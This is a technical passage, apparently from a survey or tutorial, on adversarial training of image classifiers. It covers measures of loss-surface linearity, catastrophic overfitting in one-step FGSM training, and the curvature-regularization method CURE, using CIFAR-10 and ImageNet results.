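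Finding $\gamma$ requires a separate attack that maximizes the approximation error instead of the loss. Qin and colleagues use 50 PGD steps with the Adam optimizer and a step size of 0.1. Up to its sign, the gradient of the error is the difference between the loss gradients at $x+\delta$ and at $x$. The gradient at $x$ is computed only once, so each step needs one new gradient, and the whole search takes about 51 forward and 51 backward passes. The search has to start away from the unmodified image, where the error and its gradient are both zero.

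On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Qin and colleagues found values around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. An error of 10 in the loss corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in the probability of the correct class, and an error of 0.1 to a factor of 1.1.

The search can miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on $\gamma$, and the reliability of the guarantee about FGSM depends on how well the search works. Gradient masking can mislead the search just as it misleads PGD. The result also depends on the network's confidence, since rescaling the logits can change $\gamma$ a lot without changing any of the network's decisions.

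### Gradient alignment

A cheaper approach is to compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at one random point in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the average, over images and random perturbations $\eta$, of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^d .$$

One measure is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It is 1 if the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Each sample takes two forward and two backward passes and requires no search.

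The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the two gradients, so an alignment near 1 is evidence that FGSM is a good attack on the network, but not that the network is robust.

Random points are also a mild test. Uniform noise has a root mean square of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$ per pixel value, so the random copy is only about 58% as far from the image as the FGSM example. Its direction is also unrelated to the gradient, and the loss tends to curve less along such directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They took FGSM and random perturbations that change every pixel value by 8/255, set varying fractions of the changes to zero, and computed the error of the linear approximation. The error was much higher for the FGSM perturbations, both on a normally trained ResNet-18 and on one trained with PGD.

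### The chord error

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, introduced a measure that needs no gradients at all. If a function is linear, its value at any point on a line segment is the weighted average of its values at the two ends. The procedure draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the budget around an image, picks a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and computes

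$$\Big( \ell\big((1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b) \Big)^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the vertical gap between the loss surface and the chord joining two of its points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built the training method ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) on this expression. Each sample takes three forward passes and no backward pass.

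The chord error is closely related to the curvature profile. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss, the chord error is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\,|v^\top H v|$, where $v = x_a - x_b$ and $H$ is the Hessian at the intermediate point. Each sample therefore measures the curvature in one random direction.

Because its chords are random, the chord error barely reflects curvature that lies mostly in a few directions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/3,072. The chord error also has no upper limit or natural reference value. To plot it alongside other measures, *SORA* had to take its logarithm and then shift and rescale it.

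### PertAlign

One-step adversarial training already does nearly all the work needed for a cosine. It computes one input gradient to make the attack, then backpropagates through the network on the perturbed image to update the weights. Continuing that second backward pass by one layer, to the pixels, gives another input gradient. PertAlign (perturbation alignment), which *SORA* introduced in 2026, is the cosine between the two:

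$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x'),\, \nabla_x \ell(x'+\delta)\big) .$$

Here $x'$ is the image after a random starting perturbation and $\delta$ is the attack step. PertAlign adds almost no computation during one-step training. Outside one-step training, it takes two forward and two backward passes, as many as gradient alignment.

PertAlign differs from gradient alignment mainly in its second point, which is where the attack ends. It therefore covers the direction relevant to FGSM, which usually has high curvature. *SORA* reports that gradient alignment is often higher than PertAlign on the same network.

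For small steps, *SORA* derives the approximation

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\|(H\delta)_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2},$$

where $g$ is the first gradient and $(H\delta)_\perp$ is the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to it. The same formula describes gradient alignment if the random perturbation $\eta$ takes the place of $\delta$. PertAlign shares gradient alignment's indifference to gradient length. It also compares only the two ends of the step, so a loss that rises and falls in between can go unnoticed if the gradients at the ends happen to agree.

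### The measures on two pixels

The two-variable loss $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$ is simple enough that we can compute every measure exactly. FGSM picks the wrong corner on this loss once $c$ exceeds 0.2. The table leaves out PertAlign's random start.

| | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalues | ±0.1 | ±0.3 | ±1 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chord error, average | 0.00015 | 0.0013 | 0.015 |
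| Gradient alignment, average | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| PertAlign: cosine from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.996 | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| FGSM's shortfall in loss | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

At $c = 1$, the cosine averages 0.80 over random points but is −0.20 at the FGSM point. Someone who relied on gradient alignment would see a moderate bend, even though the loss slopes against the attack at the point it reaches. The chord error also understates the problem, even with only two pixels. Its square root at $c = 1$ is 0.12, about an eighth of $\gamma$.

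Both cosines can stay high when a small gradient entry changes sign, because they give most weight to large entries. In the column for $c = 0.3$, the smaller entry changes sign and FGSM already goes to the wrong corner, yet the cosine along its path is 0.94. FGSM moves all pixels equally far, so the sign change weakens the attack more than the small drop in cosine indicates. The eigenvalues and $\gamma$ do not identify the threshold at 0.2 either, because they grow in proportion to $c$, whereas the threshold also depends on the gradient.

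### Harmless curvature

$\gamma$ and the cosines can give opposite results, as they do for the logistic loss of a linear classifier, on which FGSM always finds the worst perturbation. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, the loss rose by 1.52 more than the gradient predicted, so $\gamma$ is 1.52, which is strongly nonlinear by the standard of Qin and colleagues' measurements. But the cosine between the gradients at any two points is exactly 1.

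The change in the gradient, $H\delta$, has a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part lengthens or shortens the gradient, which changes no signs unless the gradient reverses. $\gamma$ and the chord error include the parallel part because it bends the loss. A cosine leaves it out, and *SORA*'s formula contains only the perpendicular part.

It makes sense to ignore harmless curvature when testing whether FGSM is a good enough attack, but it still raises the loss, so it matters for how much damage an attack can do. Cosines can also be slow to show overshooting. If the loss climbs to a peak along the gradient and then falls, the gradient shrinks on the way up without turning, so the cosine stays at 1 until the second point passes the peak, then drops to −1.

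### Measurements on trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed curvature profiles for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, averaged over 100 random test images. On both datasets, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples sharply lowered the curvature. Because so few directions are strongly curved, measures that rely on random directions will tend to understate the curvature along an attack's direction.

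The gradient is a better guide to the curved directions, especially on robust networks. The curvature along any direction is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared cosine between that direction and the corresponding eigenvector. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, so the largest eigenvalue would have a weight of about 18% on the original network and 81% on the fine-tuned one. The curvature along the gradient, which takes a single Hessian-vector product to compute, is therefore a reasonable substitute for the largest eigenvalue on the fine-tuned network but a poor one on the original.

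Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the chord error on a much larger scale, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. They compared three versions of the Swin Transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolutions. One was trained normally, one with a penalty on the size of the input gradient at unmodified images, and one on three-step PGD examples. The geometric means below come from the average logarithms in the paper.

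| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Chord error, mean | Chord error, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient penalty | 51.6% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 56.1% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The networks rank in the same order by linearity and by robustness, but the sizes of the differences need careful interpretation. The chord error is a squared gap between surface and chord, so the 430-fold difference in error between ordinary and adversarial training corresponds to a difference of about 21-fold in the gap itself. A minority of images also dominates the means. For the ordinary network, the mean is 130 times the geometric mean, and for all three networks the standard deviation exceeds the mean. The two robust networks differ by only 0.24 in the average base-10 logarithm, while the standard deviation across images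 is about 1.4 to 1.5. Averaging over thousands of images separates these two networks, but a measurement on one image would barely help to tell them apart.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also divided the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, by the length of the gradient, to account for the gradient, which the profile leaves out. On 3,200 images, this normalized curvature averaged around 10,000 for the ordinary network, 2.15 for the one with the gradient penalty and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one, so the two robust networks looked the same at the unmodified images. They also measured points along the path from 1,000 images to their five-step PGD examples. A short way along this path, the curvature of the gradient-penalty network rose well above that of the adversarially trained network, and its loss and gradient also grew faster. This difference, which measurements at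 the images alone would have missed, is in line with the 4.5-point gap in robust accuracy.

### Choosing a measure

PertAlign is the natural choice for monitoring one-step adversarial training because it takes almost no extra compute and follows the attack used in training. In a CIFAR-10 run that ended in catastrophic overfitting, *SORA* found that PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The chord error began to rise at about the same time, but it has no fixed scale, so an alarm level is harder to set.

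Diagnosing a finished network justifies a measure that takes more computation. $\gamma$, computed at the full budget from several random starts, limits how far FGSM can fall short, and $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$ is the increase in loss that an attack could cause if the loss were linear. If $\gamma$ is large, the cosine between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM example helps distinguish harmless curvature from curvature that misdirects the attack. The full curvature profile is worth computing on a small sample of images to find how many directions are curved.

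A training penalty must take little compute to differentiate as well as to evaluate. $\gamma$, the cosines and the finite-difference Hessian products all contain input gradients, so lowering them by changing the weights requires double backpropagation, which means differentiating through those gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this made FGSM training with a gradient-alignment penalty about three times slower, and $\gamma$ also requires an inner search. The chord error contains only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation is enough, but it is measured along random directions instead of the ones an attack would take.

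## How training on one-step attacks makes the loss surface nonlinear

A network trained on FGSM examples usually gains some robustness to PGD at first. Catastrophic overfitting then destroys that robustness, often within a single epoch. By then, the loss surface has curved in a way that makes FGSM produce harmless perturbations and miss those that would fool the network.

### How bending lowers the training loss

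One-step adversarial training lowers the average of

$$\ell\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x;\theta));\,\theta\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice in this expression because they determine both the perturbed image and the loss there. A network can reach a low training loss by classifying the whole cube of allowed images correctly, or merely by having a loss surface on which the FGSM step ends at a point with low loss. Training evaluates the loss at only one point per image, so the training loss does not distinguish between these outcomes.

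The weight update normally treats the perturbation as a constant, so no single update is designed to mislead the attack. But each update lowers the loss at the corner that FGSM picked without directly lowering it at the others. The two-variable loss from earlier, $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$, shows what can happen if $c$ is a trainable weight. FGSM always moves to $(1,1)$, where the loss rises by $1.2 - c$, so FGSM training keeps raising $c$. Up to $c = 0.2$, this also lowers the worst rise within the budget. Beyond that, the worst rise, at $(1,-1)$, grows with $c$, while the rise that FGSM finds keeps shrinking.

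On the same loss, multi-step training pushes $c$ back towards 0.2 whenever $c$ exceeds that value, because above 0.2 an attack with enough steps ends at $(1,-1)$, where lowering $c$ lowers the loss.

If $c$ exceeds 1.2, the FGSM example has a lower loss than the original image. Such examples, called abnormal adversarial examples, also occur in real networks. *SORA* links them to the collapse of one-step training and argues that training on them distorts the loss surface further.

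### Catastrophic overfitting in a training log

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack while accuracy under a stronger attack suddenly falls. The definition covers any training attack, not just FGSM. Both changes appear on training and test images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training set. Robust overfitting is a separate problem, in which robust accuracy on test images declines slowly during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw a slight decline of this kind after they had prevented catastrophic overfitting.

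They recorded a typical collapse while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. It came around epoch 23 of 30:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so PGD's extra steps barely increased the loss. Afterwards, the FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer pointed in similar directions.

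An FGSM accuracy of 86.7% is suspiciously high for a network under attack. In some runs, FGSM accuracy even exceeds clean accuracy. One likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label that the network learns to use.

Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy can both improve during the collapse, so it is visible in a training log only if the log also includes accuracy under a stronger attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, identifies a collapse from such a log when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

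A multi-step attack can miss the collapse if it is too weak. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, even as ten-step PGD broke the network. Ordinary PGD can also miss it. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a modified 100-class subset of ImageNet. After the collapse, PGD found no adversarial perturbations, but AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust.

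The size of the perturbations is another signal. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the average distortion produced by a multi-step attack during FGSM training. The distortion was high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and dropped as the collapse began around epoch 23. The drop also appeared with a two-step version of the attack, even though that version fooled the network on only 16% of images. The distortion may drop because successive steps start to cancel once the gradient changes sign along the attack's path, shortening the total perturbation.

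The timing of the collapse varies between set-ups. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw it around epoch 13 of a 200-epoch schedule, and Pan saw it between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. The perturbation budget matters more. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to 6/255 and collapses at larger budgets. On ImageNet they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and gradient alignment declined gradually, much as in multi-step training.

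### The number of attack steps

More steps during training make it harder for a bent surface to hide harmful points. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with five different numbers of PGD steps. They then tested each network with an attack that aims at every wrong class in turn:

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Approximate $\gamma$ |
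|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | 0.1 |

Training with four attack steps instead of two raises robust accuracy by 46 points as $\gamma$ drops, while going from four to sixteen adds only 0.2 points. There seems to be a threshold number of steps below which training gives no robustness and above which it keeps the loss surface nearly linear.

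Despite the zeros that Qin and colleagues reported, two-step training can produce a robust network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one at the same budget, using steps of half the budget and a short schedule with a cyclic learning rate. Their two-step training collapsed at larger budgets, so the number of steps required depends on the budget and the training settings.

### Why one-step training works at first

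If FGSM training rewards a bent surface, it may seem odd that it produces any robustness at all. Part of the explanation is that a newly initialized network is close to linear over the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved this for a network with one convolutional layer, ReLU units, normally distributed random weights and zero biases. The layer applies $m$ filters to $k$ separate patches of the image. If the patches have uniformly random pixel values, then for random noise $\eta$ within the budget,

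$$\lim_{k,m\to\infty}\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\;\ge\;\max\Big\{1-\sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{-s^2/\epsilon^2}\big)^{1/2},\;0.5\Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the component of a patch along a filter's direction. The gradient's direction in such a network changes only when units switch on or off, and noise of size $\epsilon$ can switch a unit only if $s$ is small. For typical patches $s$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, so few units switch and the bound is close to 1.

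The floor of 0.5 is the ratio we would get if the noise were strong enough to make the units' states at the two points independent. Half the units would be on at each point and a quarter would be on at both, and a quarter divided by a half is 0.5.

The lemma covers only random weights in a shallow network, but a newly initialized ResNet-18 also had a gradient alignment of 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good attack early in training, and the network learns real robustness from it. The lemma does not rule out training moving the weights to a region where alignment is low.

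### One filter that bends the surface

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then looked for the smallest network that showed this effect. They trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at 10/255. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet, with PGD accuracy and gradient alignment falling together.

After the collapse, one of the four filters resembled a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and so responds weakly to smooth areas and strongly to edges and pixel-level noise. The filter kept its direction until the end of training, but its weights and the weights leading out of it grew much larger than those of the other filters. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

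To see how one filter can do this, consider a network with only that filter. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the unit for patch $i$ is on at the original image and 0 if it is off, let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy copy, and let $u_i$ be the unit's outgoing weight. The gradient alignment is then

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2\,b_i}} .$$

On a clean image, the Laplace-like filter's output was mostly negative, so most units were off. Adding a little uniform noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradients with and without noise therefore come from largely different sets of units and have little in common. If the outgoing weights are equal and the share of active units goes from 2% to 50%, the cosine between the two gradients is at most $0.02/\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5}$, or 0.2.

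Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, but other evidence suggests that fine detail plays a part. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues slightly blurred CIFAR-10 images by removing their high-frequency content, then trained on FGSM examples at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 0.0% for FGSM training on the original images and 49.7% for PGD training on the blurred ones. At 16/255, robust accuracy was zero even with blurring. High-frequency detail can therefore contribute to the collapse, but it is not the only cause.

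### Accuracy that rises with the radius

*SORA* describes the shape of the bent surface by attacking networks with FGSM at several radii. It compares a collapsed FGSM-trained network with one trained on ten-step PGD, both for CIFAR-10:

| Radius of the test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, under FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
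| FGSM-trained, under PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained, under FGSM | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| PGD-trained, under PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

The PGD-trained network makes more errors as the radius grows, as expected. But the collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM rises from 38% to 91% between 3/255 and 5/255, then falls again. *SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted the step lengths used in training. A larger training budget moves the peak to a larger radius, and a smaller one makes the peak sharper.

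Plots of the loss show a bump close to the image and a flatter region further along the FGSM direction. *SORA* found the same shape on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of medical images. Ordinary training also left distorted surfaces, but with no consistent pattern.

At 9/255 and above, the collapsed network has a higher FGSM accuracy than the robust one, so a one-step test at a single radius can make the collapsed network look more robust. Testing at several smaller radii would expose the problem with little extra computation, because the FGSM step has the same direction at every radius. One gradient is enough, and each additional radius takes only a forward pass.

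Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trace the distortion to one-step training's use of only maximum-size perturbations, which ignores the smaller perturbations along the way. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) similarly suggests that large steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the budget while it rises inside. It also reports that training on images with large gradients is more likely to end in collapse, which makes sense if a full-length step changes the loss most on these images.

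Maximum-size perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner experiment, every perturbation also had the maximum size, but PGD determined the corners, and the network stayed robust. Maximum-size perturbations seem dangerous mainly when a single gradient determines their direction.

### The collapse batch by batch

Most logs record one value per epoch, so the collapse looks instantaneous. Pan repeated FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

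Finer measurements showed a warning sign before robust accuracy dropped. The cosine between the direction of FGSM, the attack used for training, and a PGD direction first fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robust accuracy then dropped over about 75 batches.

The images also failed at different times. Of the images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images tended to have a smaller gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the wrong classes. A second, independent run reproduced much of the order in which images failed, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

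Pan kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. He then moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole path and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end. Robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the second half of the path. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

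This does not fit well with the idea that bending the surface lowers the training loss, or with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's log, in which FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse. Part of the difference may come from Pan's use of label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With a smoothing value of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change in loss is then between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those values, which is small but not negligible.

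Pan also notes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, strong enough to eventually pull the running average along. The feedback explanation predicts such a bias, and a random walk would not produce one. The interpolation shows that no barrier in the training loss separates robust weights from collapsed ones, but it doesn't show how much of the movement is drift and how much comes from a small but steady gain.

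It is also unclear where in the network the damage occurs. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that earlier layers distort sooner and more severely than later ones. Pan found the largest weight changes in later layers, where eight convolutions accounted for 58% of the squared change. These results may be compatible, because the later layers of a ResNet hold most of its weights and a small change to an early layer can affect everything after it. When Pan restored the healthy values of the one-fifth of weight arrays that had changed most, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage was therefore spread across the network, unlike in the four-filter example, where it was confined to a few parts.

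### Is nonlinearity the cause or a symptom?

The loss FGSM reaches is at most $2\gamma$ below the loss at the worst perturbation, so a network with $\gamma$ close to zero cannot resist FGSM confidently and fail completely under PGD. The collapse therefore requires a nonlinear loss surface. Researchers still don't know whether the nonlinearity triggers the collapse, or what makes the surface nonlinear.

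The best evidence that nonlinearity triggers the collapse comes from experiments that limit it. Qin and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy from two-step adversarial training, but 44.5% when they instead used two steps to find and penalize the linear approximation error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty on low gradient alignment to FGSM training and saw no collapse, even after 200 epochs. Gradient alignment also starts to fall before robust accuracy does, which further supports this explanation.

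However, a penalty can change more than a network's linearity, and it does not always work. *SORA* tried the gradient-alignment penalty at five strengths on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, and the best accuracy under PGD was 8.65%. The penalty may have failed to keep the surface linear along the attack's path, since it compares gradients only at random points.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. They trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. When they kept gradient alignment, a measure of local linearity, high, robustness did not decline. When they did not, alignment fell considerably, but robustness kept rising for a time. Robustness later declined, then recovered between about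 epochs 20 and 60 although alignment was almost zero.

Their first conclusion agrees with the bound on FGSM's shortfall. The second rests on weaker evidence, because the network was far smaller than those in the other studies and robustness was tested on only 1,000 images. The only attack was ten-step PGD, which can itself fail on a strongly nonlinear surface, so some of the apparent recovery could be gradient masking. Still, the delay between the fall in alignment and the fall in robustness is a reason not to treat every drop in alignment as a collapse.

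Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y).$$

Each entry of $v(y)$ is 1 or −1, so $\beta$ is the size of the change to each pixel value. The patterns identify the class perfectly and are easy to learn, but an attacker whose budget is close to $\beta$ can largely erase them.

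At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the result depended on their strength, $\beta$. If $\beta$ was much smaller than the budget, the network did not use the patterns and trained normally. If $\beta$ was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. If the two were similar, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The researchers produced the same effect on other datasets, including SVHN, and with a larger network.

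They then tested which information the networks used by removing the patterns or swapping them between classes. With $\beta$ at 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, networks trained normally used only the patterns. PGD-trained networks combined the patterns with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network did the same until training collapsed at about epoch 8, and then it relied on the patterns alone. The attack had stopped working, so training no longer required the harder features.

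The curvature of the loss surface, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged over 100 training images, rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the same two phases on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

They suggest that curvature rises early because a network needs a more nonlinear function to combine the two kinds of features. To test this, they removed from each image the component that overlapped with the patterns, so that the two no longer interacted. Curvature then stayed low under both kinds of training, and no setting they tried led to a collapse.

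On this account, nonlinearity grows because the network needs it to classify the data robustly. Once it is large enough, it makes FGSM ineffective, and the network can return to relying on easier features. The experiments support this sequence well for the added patterns. The evidence is less direct for natural images, because nobody has identified which features would play the same role.

One-step training can also collapse without the bump that *SORA* describes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks on a single step of DeepFool, which stops at the predicted decision boundary. Training collapsed as the attack's perturbations shrank until they did no damage. No new boundary appeared along the attack's direction, and longer perturbations remained more harmful than shorter ones.

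DeepFool's step length is the gap between two logits divided by the size of the gradient of that gap, so a steep slope at the image shortens the step. If the slope stayed that steep, the short step would still reach the boundary. The step falls short, which implies that the surface levels off beyond the image. The linear approximation fails here as well, but it gives DeepFool the wrong distance, whereas FGSM always moves the full distance and ends up at the wrong point.

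## Curvature regularization (CURE)

Multi-step adversarial training makes networks robust and makes their loss nearly linear around each image. The near-linearity may explain the robustness, or both may come from some other effect of the training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether low curvature is the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the curvature of decision boundaries much more than the architecture or clean accuracy did, and that adversarial training flattened boundaries most near the images. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, and a different change could be responsible for the robustness, so measurements on trained networks cannot show whether flat boundaries cause it.

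Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried what they call a synthesis approach. They lowered the curvature directly, without training the network to classify perturbed images, and checked whether it became robust. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), adds a curvature penalty to the ordinary training loss.

### Curvature and the shortest harmful perturbation

The reason to expect robustness from low curvature is a theorem about classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier is right as long as the loss stays below a threshold $t$, which for the cross-entropy loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss margin $c = t - \ell(x)$ is how far the loss can rise before the classifier makes an error. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu \ge 0$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$, and $u$ the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1. If the loss is exactly quadratic around $x$, the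 shortest perturbation that causes an error, $r^*$, satisfies

$$\rho(\|g\|) \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \rho(|g^\top u|), \qquad \rho(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}.$$

All lengths are Euclidean. $\rho(s)$ is the distance over which a loss with starting slope $s$ and constant second derivative $\nu$ rises by $c$.

The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length $\alpha$ can raise the loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha$ through the gradient and $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$ through the curvature. An error requires a rise of at least $c$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives the bound. The upper bound requires only one perturbation that causes an error. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along $u$ or $-u$, whichever makes the gradient term nonnegative, raises the loss by exactly $|g^\top u|\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives $\alpha = \rho(|g^\top u|)$. The two bounds are equal when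 the gradient is parallel to $u$.

The table shows the bounds for a loss margin of 1 and a gradient whose component along $u$ is half its length. (The margin is for illustration only, since with two classes and cross-entropy it cannot exceed 0.69.)

| Largest eigenvalue | Gradient length | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
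| Near 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the gradient fixed, more curvature lets a shorter perturbation cause an error. The last row shows that a linear loss is not robust if its gradient is large, since an attacker there needs to move only 0.1 to cause an error. With a gradient length of 1, the lower bound falls to 0.1 only when the eigenvalue reaches 180.

Under the quadratic assumption, low upward curvature is nevertheless necessary for robustness. Even if the gradient is zero, moving a distance $\alpha$ along $u$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$, so $\|r^*\|$ is at most $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. A network that is robust to every perturbation shorter than $R$ must therefore have $\nu \le 2c/R^2$. For example, with a margin of $c = 1$ and $R = 1$, the largest eigenvalue $\nu$ can be at most 2.

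The theorem varies the curvature while holding the gradient and the loss margin fixed, but in real training these change too. It also measures perturbations by Euclidean length. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of length about $55\epsilon$, so converting the bounds to a per-pixel budget can loosen them by a factor of up to 55.

The quadratic assumption is the most serious limitation, because the loss around a confidently classified image is often flat at first and steep further out. For example, if the linear classifier with logistic loss from earlier has weights of length 1, an image with a margin $m$ of 5 is at a distance of 5 from the decision boundary. But the slope and second derivative at the image are both only about 0.007, and a quadratic with those values reaches the threshold at a distance of 13.4. Since the gradient lies along $u$, both bounds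 equal this incorrect distance. The lower bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a real network.

### From eigenvalues to a single direction

CURE's penalty starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which treats upward and downward curvature alike and gives the most weight to the largest eigenvalues. This sum equals the trace of $H^2$. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal entries, the average of $z_i z_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so

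$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathrm{trace}(H^2) = \mathbb{E}\big[z^\top H^2 z\big] = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 .$$

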